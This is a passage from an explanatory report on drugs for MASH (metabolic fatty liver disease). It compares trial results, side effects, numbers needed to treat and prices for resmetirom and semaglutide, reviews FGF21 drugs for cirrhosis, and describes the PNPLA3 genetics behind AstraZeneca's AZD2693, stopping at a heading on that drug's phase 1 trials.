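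All four approvals cover adults with F2 or F3 fibrosis but not cirrhosis. They are provisional because both regulators relied on biopsies. In Europe they are formally conditional, and the agency reviews new evidence every year.

British regulators approved semaglutide for MASH in July 2026, and China approved it on 10 September, according to Sixth Tone's *China Approves Obesity Drug for Severe Fatty Liver Disease* (2026).

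### How the drugs work

Thyroid hormone makes cells burn more fuel. It acts through two forms of a receptor: alpha, the main form in the heart and bones, and beta, the main form in the liver. Taking ordinary thyroid hormone to clear liver fat could therefore cause a racing heart and thinning bones. Resmetirom activates the beta form much more strongly than the alpha form, and the liver absorbs more of it than most other tissues do.

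Inside a liver cell, the activated receptor turns on genes that help mitochondria take in fatty acids and burn them. The liver then stores less fat, and fewer partly processed fats remain to injure its cells. The European Medicines Agency says the receptor works poorly in people with MASH, so the drug partly restores a normal process. Resmetirom also lowers LDL cholesterol by making the liver clear more cholesterol from the blood, whereas obeticholic acid raised LDL cholesterol.

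Semaglutide mimics GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It reduces appetite by acting on the brain and helps the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high. Liver cells have few GLP-1 receptors, if any, so semaglutide probably helps the liver mostly indirectly. Weight loss lowers insulin resistance, which reduces the two largest sources of liver fat: fatty acids from fat tissue and fat the liver makes itself.

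Weight loss may not explain the whole effect, and the FDA allows for other mechanisms that researchers do not fully understand. Schattenberg's *ESSENCE* (2026), presented that November, analysed trial patients with a body mass index (BMI) below 27, who were at most slightly overweight. Their liver enzymes and blood markers of fibrosis improved more on semaglutide than on placebo. Novo Nordisk publicised the result the same day in *Novo post hoc analysis finds Wegovy® 2.4 mg was associated with improvements* (2026).

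That is useful evidence for treating leaner patients, but it does not show that semaglutide works without weight loss, because lean people lose weight on it too. The average BMI in the trial was about 35, so the subgroup was probably small, and the researchers chose the analysis after they knew the main results.

### The two large trials

Stephen Harrison and colleagues reported Madrigal's MAESTRO-NASH trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2024. They randomly assigned 966 adults to 80 mg of resmetirom a day, 100 mg a day or a placebo, and repeated the biopsy after 52 weeks. About 62% of the patients had F3 fibrosis, a third had F2 and the remaining 5% had a form of F1. Two-thirds had type 2 diabetes.

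Novo Nordisk's ESSENCE trial has 1,197 patients. Arun Sanyal, Philip Newsome and colleagues reported on the first 800 in the same journal in 2025. Two patients received semaglutide for each one on placebo, and the dose rose over 16 weeks to 2.4 mg a week. The second biopsy came at 72 weeks. Everyone had F2 or F3 fibrosis when they joined. Newsome, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Semaglutide 2.4 mg in Participants With Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis* that just over two-thirds of participants had F3 and just over half had type 2 diabetes.

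Each trial measured both of the standard biopsy endpoints. Two reviews, *Resmetirom for MASH* and *Metabolic Health*, give the published results.

| Trial and treatment | Patients | MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | Fibrosis improved, MASH no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO-NASH, resmetirom 80 mg | 322 | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| MAESTRO-NASH, resmetirom 100 mg | 323 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| MAESTRO-NASH, placebo | 321 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
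| ESSENCE, semaglutide 2.4 mg | 534 | 62.9% | 36.8% |
| ESSENCE, placebo | 266 | 34.3% | 22.4% |

Every difference from placebo in the table is statistically significant. Obeticholic acid had shown a significant benefit over placebo only on fibrosis, and only at its higher dose.

The resmetirom results vary with the method of analysis, but the drug still outperforms placebo. The European agency counted only the 917 patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis, and found that fibrosis improved in 27% to 29% of patients on the drug and 17% on placebo. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points. Dropping 49 patients cannot explain the whole change in the figures, so the agency probably also treated missing biopsies differently. When the FDA announced the US approval, it reported two pathologists' readings separately. One found that MASH had resolved in 24% of patients on the 100 mg dose and the other in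 36%, compared with 9% and 13% on placebo.

Semaglutide's fibrosis result was more of a surprise. In an earlier phase 2 trial of 320 people, described in *Emerging role of GLP-1 mono, dual, and triple agonists*, MASH resolved in 59% of patients on the highest daily dose and 17% on placebo. But fibrosis improved in 43% and 33% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. *Potential Physiological Convergence Between GLP-1 Receptor Signaling and Hepatocyte TAZ*, a review of how GLP-1 drugs affect the liver, suggests that inflammation responds to treatment faster than established scar tissue does.

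That may be true, but the phase 2 trial lasted 72 weeks, as long as the first part of ESSENCE, so time alone cannot explain why only the larger trial succeeded. The phase 2 groups had about 80 people each, too few to detect a ten-point difference reliably. If Novo Nordisk had taken the fibrosis result at face value, it might have dropped a drug that works.

### Side effects

Diarrhoea, the main side effect of resmetirom, affected 27% of patients on 80 mg and 33% on 100 mg, compared with 16% on placebo, and typically lasted two to three weeks. Nausea was also more common than on placebo. According to the US label, 8 per 100 patients per year stopped treatment because of side effects on 100 mg, compared with 5 on 80 mg and 4 on placebo.

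Madrigal also ran a 52-week safety trial, MAESTRO-NAFLD-1, in people with presumed MASH that had not been confirmed by biopsy. *Resmetirom for nonalcoholic fatty liver disease* reports side effects in 86% of patients on 100 mg, 88% on 80 mg and 82% on placebo. The excess was mostly diarrhoea and nausea in the first weeks of treatment.

The harms that made obeticholic acid fail are mild or rare with resmetirom. In MAESTRO-NASH, LDL cholesterol fell by 14% to 16% on resmetirom and did not change on placebo. Up to one patient in ten may have itching, according to the European agency, and gallbladder inflammation affects at most one in 1,000. But the US label warns of liver injury, because one trial patient's liver enzymes rose sharply, then recovered after the patient stopped taking the drug.

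In ESSENCE, patients on semaglutide had higher rates than those on placebo of nausea (36% vs 13%), diarrhoea (27% vs 12%), constipation (22% vs 8%) and vomiting (19% vs 6%). Few patients stopped treatment because of side effects (2.6% on semaglutide and 3.3% on placebo).

Patients in trials get more support than most patients and stay on treatment longer. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues followed about 125,000 Americans who had started a GLP-1 drug for any reason, and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 47% of those with type 2 diabetes and 65% of those without it had stopped within a year. Side effects, cost and insurance all contributed. Because MASH takes decades to develop, it probably needs treatment for far longer than a year, so patients who stop early could lose much of semaglutide's benefit.

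### How many patients must take each drug

Some patients on placebo also improve, so the share who respond on a drug overstates what the drug does. Doctors often use the number needed to treat (NNT) instead:

NNT = 1 ÷ (response rate on the drug − response rate on placebo)

In MAESTRO-NASH, 25.9% of people on 100 mg of resmetirom improved by a fibrosis stage after a year, compared with 14.2% on placebo. With that difference of 11.7 percentage points, about nine people must take the drug for a year for one more of them to improve by a stage. At the 80 mg dose, the number is ten.

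According to the European Medicines Agency, fibrosis improved in 197 of 534 patients on semaglutide (36.9%) and 59 of 266 on placebo (22.2%). With a difference of 14.7 percentage points, about seven people must take semaglutide for 72 weeks for one more to improve than would on placebo.

Both numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for semaglutide's effect on fibrosis runs from 7.5 to 21.3 percentage points, so the NNT could be anywhere from about 5 to 13. A rough calculation for 100 mg of resmetirom gives a range of about 6 to 18.

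The same calculation for obeticholic acid, using the original biopsy readings, also gives nine. The FDA rejected that drug but approved resmetirom, even though their effects on scarring were almost the same. Resmetirom resolved MASH in many more patients, but the larger difference was in safety. Its safety also weakened the FDA's objection that clinics could not reliably identify patients at F2 and F3, because giving a fairly safe drug to someone at F1 wastes money but does little harm. The US label for resmetirom does not require a biopsy.

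### Why these trials cannot rank the drugs

Semaglutide's figure of seven, compared with nine for resmetirom, does not show that it is the stronger drug, because the patients who took placebo had very different results in the two trials. MASH resolved in 34% of them in ESSENCE and 10% in MAESTRO-NASH.

Part of the gap comes from how the trials defined success. Besides the usual criteria for MASH resolution, MAESTRO-NASH required the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning to fall by at least two points. A patient whose scores went from 2 for fat, 1 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning to 2, 1 and 0 would count as a success in ESSENCE but not in MAESTRO-NASH. ESSENCE also gave the liver 20 more weeks to improve, and the trials used different pathologists.

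Adjusting for placebo does not settle which drug works better, because the ranking depends on whether you subtract the placebo rate or divide by it. Semaglutide resolved MASH in 28.7 more patients per 100 than placebo, and resmetirom's higher dose in 20.2 more. But resmetirom's resolution rate was triple that of placebo, while semaglutide's was just under double. The ranking reverses in the same way for fibrosis. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to one drug or the other, and has the same pathologists read every slide, could show which works better.

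Doctors mostly choose between the two drugs for other reasons. Rafoth suggests semaglutide for patients whose main problems include obesity or diabetes, and resmetirom for those who want a treatment aimed at the liver without much weight loss. In ESSENCE, patients on semaglutide lost an average of 10.5% of their weight, compared with 2.0% on placebo. For someone with obesity and heart disease, that could matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in fibrosis response. Wegovy is also approved in the US to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in people at high risk.

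### The outcome trials

Both trials are still running to find out whether the changes on biopsy lead to fewer liver failures, transplants and deaths. MAESTRO-NASH lasts 54 months, according to *Drug Pipeline for MASLD*, an overview of resmetirom's trials. ESSENCE lasts 240 weeks, or a little over four and a half years. When Novo Nordisk announced the first ESSENCE results in 2024, it expected the final ones in 2029.

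A different resmetirom trial should report sooner. Madrigal enrolled 845 people with compensated cirrhosis, who reach liver failure much faster than people at F2 or F3. The company said on a February 2026 investor call, covered by MarketBeat, that it expected results in 2027. David Soergel, its chief medical officer, said 5% to 10% of such patients would normally have a serious event each year. For this trial, that means roughly 40 to 85 events a year, enough to detect a large benefit within a few years but perhaps not a small one.

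Soergel also described 122 people with cirrhosis who had taken resmetirom in an earlier study. Of those who began with dangerously high pressure in the vein feeding the liver, 65% had moved into a lower-risk category by the second year. There was no placebo group, so it is hard to say how many would have moved without the drug.

A good result in cirrhosis would make it much more likely that resmetirom also helps at F2 and F3, but a bad result would be harder to interpret, because a drug can fail in cirrhosis and still work at earlier stages. Semaglutide missed both biopsy endpoints in a phase 2 trial in compensated cirrhosis, as *Semaglutide in Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatohepatitis* reports, and then succeeded in ESSENCE.

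### Price, sales and uptake

Madrigal launched resmetirom in the United States at a list price of $47,400 a year. In 2023, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses drug prices, had estimated a fair price at $39,600 to $50,100 a year. That estimate assumed that improvements on biopsy would lead to less liver failure later. At the launch price, one extra improvement in fibrosis costs about $427,000, because it requires treating nine people for a year.

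Insurers pay less than the list price. Madrigal Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported fourth-quarter 2025 sales of $321.1 million and more than 36,250 patients on resmetirom at year-end. Multiplying those sales by four and dividing by the number of patients gives about $35,000 per patient per year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because fewer people were taking the drug earlier in the quarter.

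Wegovy is much cheaper than resmetirom. Its US list price was about $1,350 a month, or $16,200 a year, when the FDA approved it for MASH. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk cut the price for Americans paying cash to $349 a month.

Even so, semaglutide has not stopped resmetirom's growth. Sales reached $958.4 million in 2025, the drug's first full year on the market. Madrigal warned investors to expect a seasonal dip at the start of 2026 as patients renewed their insurance, according to Fierce Pharma's *Madrigal embraces Novo competition as Rezdiffra narrowly misses $1B mark in '25*. The dip was small, with Madrigal Pharmaceuticals reporting sales of $311.3 million for the first quarter. Griffin (2026), in *Madrigal Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, gives $364.3 million for the second. In the third quarter, sales rose to $431 million, up by half from a year earlier, and Madrigal made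 its first profit, according to The Biotech Times' *Madrigal Pharmaceuticals hits profitability as Rezdiffra tops $1bn* (2026). Sales over the latest four quarters totaled about $1.4 billion.

Nobody can make the same calculation for semaglutide, because Novo Nordisk reports a single sales figure for Wegovy across all its uses. Many people with undiagnosed MASH probably already take semaglutide for obesity or diabetes.

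Most eligible patients still take neither drug for MASH. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Madrigal aimed at launch to reach about 315,000 Americans with moderate to advanced scarring. By the end of 2025, the company had reached about one in nine of them, and the total pool of patients is much larger.

NICE, the agency that decides which treatments are worth their cost to Britain's health service, backed semaglutide for MASH on 3 December 2026. pharmaphorum's *NICE backs NHS use of Novo's Wegovy for liver disease* (2026) gives NICE's estimate that more than 600,000 of the roughly 3.3 million people with MASH in the UK could be eligible. If the same share of American patients qualified, that would be about 2.7 million people.

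### Comparisons from ordinary practice

The companies have started to compare the drugs using medical records. *Semaglutide Linked to Lower Liver Enzymes, Weight in Real-World MASH Data* (Brooks, 2026) summarises two such analyses, which Novo Nordisk announced on 6 November 2026. One compared people with MASH who started semaglutide with people who did not, and the other compared semaglutide with resmetirom. In both, people taking semaglutide had better results for liver enzymes, body weight and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

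Semaglutide was almost certain to do better than resmetirom on weight and blood sugar, because it is a drug for diabetes and obesity and resmetirom treats neither. Those two results therefore show little about the liver. The liver enzyme results are more informative, but enzymes are a poor guide to scarring. Doctors also tend to give semaglutide to heavier patients with diabetes, who have more room to improve on all three measures. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug.

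At a European liver congress in May 2026, Madrigal presented two sets of its own results from patients who had taken resmetirom for up to a year in ordinary practice, and an analysis of the drug's effects on cholesterol. Independent comparisons would be more convincing than either company's.

Even careful doctors can misjudge how well a drug is working. Alkhouri looks for a 30% fall in liver stiffness after a year on resmetirom. *Focus on Semaglutide 2.4 mg/week for the Treatment of Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis* reports that 52% of patients on semaglutide in the ESSENCE trial had a fall that large, but so did 30% on placebo. If liver stiffness varies as much in resmetirom patients, many who meet the target would have met it without the drug.

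The companies paid for both large trials, so confidence in either drug depends on how well its maker collected the data. On 11 November 2026 Hagens Berman, a US law firm that represents shareholders, announced in its *MDGL INVESTIGATION NOTICE* (2026) that it was investigating Madrigal after a whistleblower alleged problems with the integrity of its clinical data. Firms like this often publish such notices to find clients. The allegation would matter a great deal if a regulator confirmed it, but for now it is not a good reason to doubt the MAESTRO-NASH results.

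### What a new drug would have to beat

The approvals show that a drug can improve MASH enough, and safely enough, to satisfy the FDA, which removes one large risk for a company starting now. Resmetirom was the first to do so, in 2024, with a 10- to 12-percentage-point effect on fibrosis. Its sales also show that American insurers will pay tens of thousands of dollars a year per patient for that effect before anyone knows whether it prevents liver failure.

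The approvals also count against AstraZeneca's claim that MASH lacked treatments because researchers could not find its root drivers. Both drugs act on targets that scientists had known for decades. Resmetirom began as a cholesterol drug and semaglutide as a diabetes drug, and neither required the discovery of a new cause of MASH.

But a new drug would face stronger competition than Madrigal's did. Many patients with MASH also have obesity or diabetes, and semaglutide treats those conditions too. It also lowers the risk of heart attacks. A new drug that only matched its effect on the liver would be a worse choice for most of these patients. Semaglutide's main US patent should expire around 2032, so cheap copies could already be on sale by the time any drug from the insitro work reaches the market.

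Accelerated approval may also become harder to get. US rules reserve it for drugs that offer a meaningful advantage over available treatments. Under FDA guidance from 2014, a drug that won accelerated approval on a surrogate endpoint does not count as an available treatment until its maker has confirmed the benefit. Resmetirom and semaglutide therefore do not count yet. If their outcome trials succeed by 2029, they will, and a drug that enters large trials in the 2030s may have to show an advantage over them. Its maker would probably also have to test it in patients who already take one of the two, since few people would accept years of placebo when effective drugs exist. The added benefit would be smaller than the benefit over placebo alone, so the trial would need more patients to detect it.

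The best opening for a new drug is among patients whose scarring does not improve on the approved ones. Scarring did not improve in about 74% of patients on the higher dose of resmetirom and 63% of those on semaglutide. These figures overstate the failure rate because biopsies miss some real improvements, and because the endpoint does not count it as a success when a drug keeps a patient at F3 who would otherwise have reached cirrhosis. Even with generous allowance for both, probably hundreds of thousands of people in the United States alone would not get enough help from either drug.

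Resmetirom and semaglutide both work mainly by reducing the fat and injury that lead to scarring, and depend on the liver to clear the scar. A drug that acted directly on the scarring could help patients whose livers do not clear it, and doctors could add it to either drug. Madrigal has more than ten MASH programmes in development and already plans to build combination treatments around resmetirom.

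## Efruxifermin and the patients whose MASH has reached cirrhosis

As of October 2026, regulators had approved no drug for people whose MASH had reached cirrhosis, although these patients are the most likely to need a transplant or die of liver failure soon. Efruxifermin, a weekly injection, has produced the best evidence so far that a drug can reverse scarring at this stage. Novo Nordisk bought Akero Therapeutics, the drug's developer, in 2025, and GSK and Roche bought similar drugs that year.

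### Why cirrhosis is the largest gap

At least 1.3 million Americans have cirrhosis caused by MASH, according to Noureddin (2025), who led efruxifermin's main trial in these patients. Many more people have F2 or F3 fibrosis, but fibrosis advances on average about one stage every seven years, so someone at F2 takes about 14 years to reach cirrhosis. Madrigal estimates that 5% to 10% of patients with compensated cirrhosis have a serious liver event each year, which implies that between 23% and 41% will have one within five years.

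Cirrhosis is also the hardest stage to treat, because the liver has to break down thick bands of scar that formed over decades. This can happen, though doctors long thought it was impossible. Biopsies of patients with viral hepatitis showed that some of their cirrhosis had receded after they took drugs that suppressed the virus. In some cases this took five years, and MASH trials rarely last that long. Some patients also have "burnt-out" MASH, in which the fat and inflammation that caused the scarring have largely gone, so a drug that works by clearing fat is likely to do little for them.

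Noureddin lists seven drugs that had failed to reduce fibrosis in MASH cirrhosis, including selonsertib and semaglutide. Semaglutide's trial had only 71 patients. Fibrosis improved in 10.6% of those on the drug and 29.2% of those on placebo, according to the review *Fibrosis Reversal in Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis*, which describes the trial as too small and too short to determine what semaglutide can do. The placebo figure probably comes from 7 of 24 patients, and biopsy results can vary widely in a group that small.

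### How efruxifermin imitates FGF21

FGF21 is a hormone that the liver releases under metabolic strain, such as fasting, a large excess of carbohydrate, or alcohol. Among other things, it makes the liver burn more fat. People with obesity, type 2 diabetes or MASH already have high levels of FGF21, but Holleboom and Schattenberg (2026) suggest in *The use of FGF21 analogues in MASH and MASH cirrhosis* that these patients' tissues respond poorly to it, much as they do to insulin. One possible cause is a shortage of beta-klotho, a protein that FGF21 needs to activate its receptors. A large, steady dose may overcome this resistance, though researchers have not fully established that the resistance exists in people.

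The body breaks down natural FGF21 too quickly for it to be a useful drug. Akero joined two modified copies of the hormone to an antibody fragment, which keeps them in the blood long enough for weekly injections.

Efruxifermin makes fat cells release fewer fatty acids and more adiponectin, a hormone that improves the body's response to insulin, and it makes liver cells produce less new fat, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of efruxifermin’s efficacy in improving liver fibrosis*. Semaglutide also reduces these two sources of liver fat, but mostly through weight loss, whereas the average weight of patients on efruxifermin changed little during its trials.

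FGF21 drugs reduce liver fat, which should reduce injury and therefore scarring, but they may also directly make the stellate cells that produce scar tissue less active. This direct effect would matter most in cirrhosis, where removing fat may achieve little, but it is much harder to demonstrate in patients than the effect on fat.

### HARMONY and SYMMETRY

Akero tested efruxifermin in two phase 2b trials that each lasted 96 weeks. HARMONY had 126 adults with F2 or F3 fibrosis, two-thirds of them at F3. SYMMETRY had 181 with compensated cirrhosis. Both trials randomly assigned patients to 28 mg a week, 50 mg a week or a placebo, and scheduled biopsies at the start, partway through and at the end.

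The early result in SYMMETRY was a clear failure. After 36 weeks, fibrosis had improved without worsening of MASH in 18% of patients on 28 mg, 19% on 50 mg and 13% on placebo. Akero had expected 42% to improve on the drug and 12% on placebo, so the gap was about 5 percentage points instead of 30. Houston Methodist's *New drug shows first evidence of reversing cirrhosis in metabolic liver disease*, a release from Noureddin's own hospital, nonetheless says the trial "narrowly missed" its main endpoint. Akero's forecast drew partly on a small earlier study, *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled phase IIa trial of efruxifermin*, in which 20 patients with cirrhosis took the drug for 16 weeks. Their blood markers of scarring improved, but only some of the patients agreed to a second biopsy.

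The trial continued, and by 96 weeks fibrosis had improved in 21% of patients on 28 mg and 29% on 50 mg, compared with 11% on placebo. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Noureddin estimated the benefit of the higher dose at 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30. About six people would therefore need to take that dose for almost two years for one more to improve by a stage, but the number could be from 3 to 50.

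This is promising but not proof. ConsultantLive (2025) gives a p-value of 0.031 for the higher dose at 96 weeks, just above the 0.025 threshold that a trial of two doses normally has to meet. SYMMETRY had also missed its main endpoint earlier, so by the usual rules no later result could count as confirmed.

Other measures also mostly favored the drug. The Enhanced Liver Fibrosis (ELF) score, which combines three blood markers of scarring, fell by at least half a point in 60% of patients on 50 mg and 14% on placebo. Among patients who still had active MASH at the start, it resolved in 42% on the drug and 13% on placebo. The liver stiffness result was less convincing, because stiffness fell by 7.1 kilopascals on 50 mg but also by 4.4 on placebo.

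### How missing biopsies change the numbers

Only 134 of 181 patients in SYMMETRY and 88 of 126 in HARMONY had the final biopsy. Analysts can count the rest as failures, which is the cautious convention, or leave them out. The table shows that this choice makes a large difference. It draws on Noureddin, Brooks's *Efruxifermin Shows Durable Antifibrotic Response in MASH Through 96 Weeks* (2026) and the review *A new era in the treatment of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*.

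| Trial and time of biopsy | Patients counted | Fibrosis improved, placebo | Fibrosis improved, 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONY, 24 weeks | Only those with a biopsy | 20% | 41% |
| HARMONY, 96 weeks | Only those with a biopsy | 24% | 75% |
| HARMONY, 96 weeks | Everyone | 19% | 49% |
| SYMMETRY, 36 weeks | Only those with a biopsy | 14% | 24% |
| SYMMETRY, 36 weeks | Everyone | 13% | 19% |
| SYMMETRY, 96 weeks | Only those with a biopsy | 15% | 39% |
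| SYMMETRY, 96 weeks | Everyone | 11% | 29% |

Akero's announcement of the 96-week SYMMETRY results led with the larger figure, a 24-point benefit, as BioSpace's *Akero Rebounds as Benefit Deepens in Key Mid-Stage MASH Trial* reported. That figure includes only patients who had a biopsy.

Leaving out patients who had no final biopsy is risky because those who stay in a trial for two years are often those who tolerate the drug and feel it is working. Judging by the two sets of percentages, about 35% of HARMONY patients on 50 mg had no final biopsy, compared with about 21% on placebo. Counting every missing patient as a failure is probably too harsh, since some would have improved. A reasonable middle course is to assume they did as well as patients on placebo, which gives a benefit of about 18 percentage points in SYMMETRY and 33 in HARMONY. Both are close to the cautious figures, so those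 are the better guide.

Even so, HARMONY's result is impressive. Resmetirom and semaglutide beat placebo on fibrosis by about 12 and 15 percentage points in their large trials. Part of the difference may be because HARMONY ran longer than either of those trials had when its patients had their second biopsy. HARMONY was also far smaller, and its confidence interval runs from 12 to 49 points. Elafibranor and cenicriviroc both failed in phase 3 after encouraging results in small groups of patients.

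### Whether the response lasts

On 13 October 2026, two days before AstraZeneca announced its deal with insitro, Arun Sanyal presented an analysis of how patients' scarring changed over time. Brooks reported that 11 of 12 early responders on 50 mg in HARMONY still had less scarring at 96 weeks, as did 9 of 12 in SYMMETRY. In SYMMETRY, 18 patients on that dose had improved by the end, so half of them must have responded after week 36.

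Those figures make it less likely that the early responses were misread biopsies, because the next biopsy would tend to correct a misreading. Sanyal and his co-investigators also argued that such early, lasting responses point to a direct effect on scarring. That is harder to accept because efruxifermin also resolves MASH within months, so early improvement in HARMONY could have followed from less fat and inflammation. In cirrhosis, where a direct effect would be most useful, the drug had not clearly beaten placebo at 36 weeks. Slow repair after the injury stops, as in viral hepatitis, would explain the SYMMETRY results at least as well as a direct effect would.

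The analysis also found a statistically significant improvement in liver stiffness with the 50 mg dose in both trials. The stiffness difference in SYMMETRY was not statistically significant in Noureddin's original report, so that result seems to depend on the statistical method.

### Side effects and the phase 3 trials

In SYMMETRY, 54% of patients on 50 mg had diarrhoea, compared with 30% on placebo, and 40% had an increased appetite, compared with 7%. Side effects led 17% to stop treatment, compared with 3% on placebo, which is a high rate for a medicine people might need for life. Bone density in the spine and hip also fell slightly, a concern because cirrhosis itself weakens bones. However, each of the three trial groups had the same number of fractures, four.

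In the SYMMETRY trial, three patients on efruxifermin developed liver failure and none on placebo did. Two of the three already had signs of advanced disease when they joined. Two-thirds of the patients in the trial were taking the drug, so even if it had no effect on liver failure, all three cases would fall in the drug groups by chance about 29% of the time. The trial was too small to show whether efruxifermin prevents or causes liver failure.

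SYNCHRONY, a programme of three phase 3 trials, is meant to answer that. SYNCHRONY Histology is designed to enrol 1,650 people with F2 or F3 fibrosis and repeat their biopsies after 52 weeks, to support accelerated approval. SYNCHRONY Outcomes is designed to enrol 1,150 people with compensated cirrhosis and will track liver failure, transplants, deaths and changes in scarring. SYNCHRONY Real-World is testing safety in 700 people diagnosed without a biopsy.

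Brooks described the Histology and Outcomes trials as still enrolling in October 2026, and Novo Nordisk does not appear to have published results from any of the three trials. A Novo Nordisk press release of 28 October, *Novo to present new liver data across Wegovy 2.4 mg* (2026), still called efruxifermin investigational.

### Efimosfermin and pegozafermin

GSK's efimosfermin stays in the body longer than efruxifermin, so patients need an injection only every four weeks. *Once-Monthly Efimosfermin Improves Fibrosis Markers in Phase 2 MASH Study* (Jennings, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of 84 people with F2 or F3 fibrosis, in which scarring improved in 45.2% of those on the drug and 20.6% of those on placebo. These figures exclude people without a usable second biopsy and fit 14 of 31 patients on the drug and 7 of 34 on placebo. Counting the missing patients as failures would give about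 33% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence for efimosfermin in cirrhosis is even more limited. Jennings describes a group of 15 patients who all knew they were taking the drug. After a year, liver stiffness had fallen by an average of 21% in the seven higher-dose patients with results. In SYMMETRY, stiffness fell by about 18% in patients on placebo.

Roche's pegozafermin, injected weekly or every two weeks, improved fibrosis in 26% to 27% of patients at stage F2 or F3 after 24 weeks, compared with 7% on placebo. Holleboom and Schattenberg add that 5 of 11 patients with cirrhosis who took it improved to an earlier stage, but only one took the placebo, too few for a real comparison. In November 2026 Abilov reported that pegozafermin lowered liver collagen in mice even when treatment began at advanced fibrosis or cirrhosis, and that it prevented liver cancer. Obeticholic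 acid also reversed cirrhosis in animals but later failed in people.

An older FGF21 drug, pegbelfermin, missed its main endpoints in two phase 2b trials, one in patients with F3 fibrosis and one in patients with cirrhosis. FGF21 drugs are therefore not guaranteed to work, though pegbelfermin may have failed because it was a weak molecule.

### What the three buyers paid

Three large companies bought into FGF21 within about five months.

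| Drug | Seller | Buyer and date of agreement | Upfront | Possible further payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efimosfermin | Boston Pharmaceuticals | GSK, May 2025 | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Pegozafermin | 89bio | Roche, September 2025 | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Efruxifermin | Akero Therapeutics | Novo Nordisk, October 2025 | $4.7 billion | $0.5 billion |

Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* lists the $4.7 billion purchase as adding a late-stage MASH therapy. The terms tie part of the drug's value to cirrhosis, because Novo Nordisk owes Akero's former shareholders the last $0.5 billion only if efruxifermin wins full US approval for compensated cirrhosis. All three buyers have planned phase 3 trials in these patients, with nearly 5,000 places in total.

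The upfront payments add up to $8.3 billion, about 200 times what AstraZeneca paid insitro a year after the last of these deals. The buyers got molecules that had already reduced scarring in patients, while AstraZeneca is paying insitro to search for targets, and none has been named yet. AstraZeneca is therefore years behind the buyers. Holleboom and Schattenberg expect the first phase 3 results for pegozafermin in 2027 and 2028, when any molecule based on a new insitro target would probably still be in the laboratory.

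If an FGF21 drug succeeds, the cirrhosis market will become more competitive, but there will probably still be room for other drugs. In SYMMETRY, about 60% of the patients who took the higher dose and had a final biopsy showed no improvement in scarring after nearly two years. If the phase 3 trials fail, the market will remain open to AstraZeneca, but the company will have less reason to think a drug can reverse cirrhosis.

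## AZD2693: AstraZeneca's failed gene silencer for MASH

AstraZeneca based its own MASH drug, AZD2693, on the strongest genetic lead in the field, a common variant of the gene PNPLA3 that makes people more likely to develop a fatty liver, scarring and cirrhosis. The drug reduces the liver's production of the protein that PNPLA3 encodes. It did this effectively in early trials, but AstraZeneca disclosed in November 2025 that the drug had not worked in phase 2. Eleven months later, the company hired insitro to look for new targets.

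### How the PNPLA3 variant traps fat

In 2008, Stefano Romeo and colleagues searched the DNA of people in the Dallas Heart Study for variants associated with liver fat. The strongest association was with a single-letter change in the gene PNPLA3. The change replaces the amino acid isoleucine (I) with methionine (M) at position 148 of the protein, so researchers call the variant I148M.

When a liver cell needs its stored triglyceride, an enzyme called ATGL breaks it down with the help of a second protein, CGI-58. Normal PNPLA3 sits on the fat droplets and also breaks down some triglyceride, and the cell regularly destroys old copies of the protein. According to *Beyond Fat* (Crespo, Alonso-Peña and colleagues, 2026), a review of the genetics of fatty liver disease, the variant protein is a weaker enzyme and the cell has trouble destroying it. It builds up on the droplets and ties up CGI-58,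 leaving less available to ATGL, so the fat stays where it is. The variant also hampers the export of fat from the cell.

Crespo and colleagues estimated that carriers have about three times the normal odds of MASLD and about twice the normal risk of cirrhosis. The effect is larger in people who inherited the variant from both parents. In 2011 Silvia Sookoian and Carlos Pirola pooled earlier studies and found that people with two copies had 73% more liver fat than people with none, and about 3.2 times the risk of fibrosis. People with one copy fell in between. In 2014 Yang-Lin Liu and colleagues estimated that, among Europeans with fatty livers, each copy multiplied the odds of liver cancer by about 2.3, so two copies multiplied them by about five. This estimate is rough because the study included only 100 cancer cases.

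The variant is common, but its frequency varies with ancestry. If p is the share of all copies of the gene that carry the variant, and people pair up regardless of whether they carry it, then p² of the population has two copies of the variant and 2p(1 − p) has one. The table applies these formulas to the frequencies that Crespo and colleagues list.

| Ancestry | Frequency of the variant (p) | People with one copy | People with two copies |
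|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 49% | 50% | 24% |
| European | 23% | 35% | 5% |
| African | 17% | 28% | 3% |

People with MASH carry the variant more often than this, because it helps cause the disease. Even so, a drug that worked only in people with two copies would suit a minority of patients in most countries.

### Why lowering the protein looked promising

Most of the harm from I148M seems to come from the altered protein itself, so a liver cell with no PNPLA3 should be better off than one full of the variant. The review *Metabolic-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* recounts that mice bred without any PNPLA3 did not develop fatty livers, whereas mice in which the altered protein built up on the droplets did. Early laboratory work had suggested that carriers became ill because they had too little working PNPLA3, since the variant broke down less triglyceride in a test tube. If that were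 the cause, a drug that removed the protein would make them worse.

Researchers have not fully settled the point. *Current Drug Development Pipeline for MASLD and MASH*, a 2026 review, still describes adequate PNPLA3 activity as necessary to keep fat from building up in the liver. But in mice carrying the human variant, an antisense drug against PNPLA3 reduced inflammation and fibrosis as well as fat, according to *Immunological mechanisms and therapeutic targets of fatty liver diseases*.

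Human genetics also linked PNPLA3, unlike selonsertib's target ASK1, to every stage of the disease, from fat buildup in the liver to death from liver failure.

### AZD2693 and its phase 1 trials

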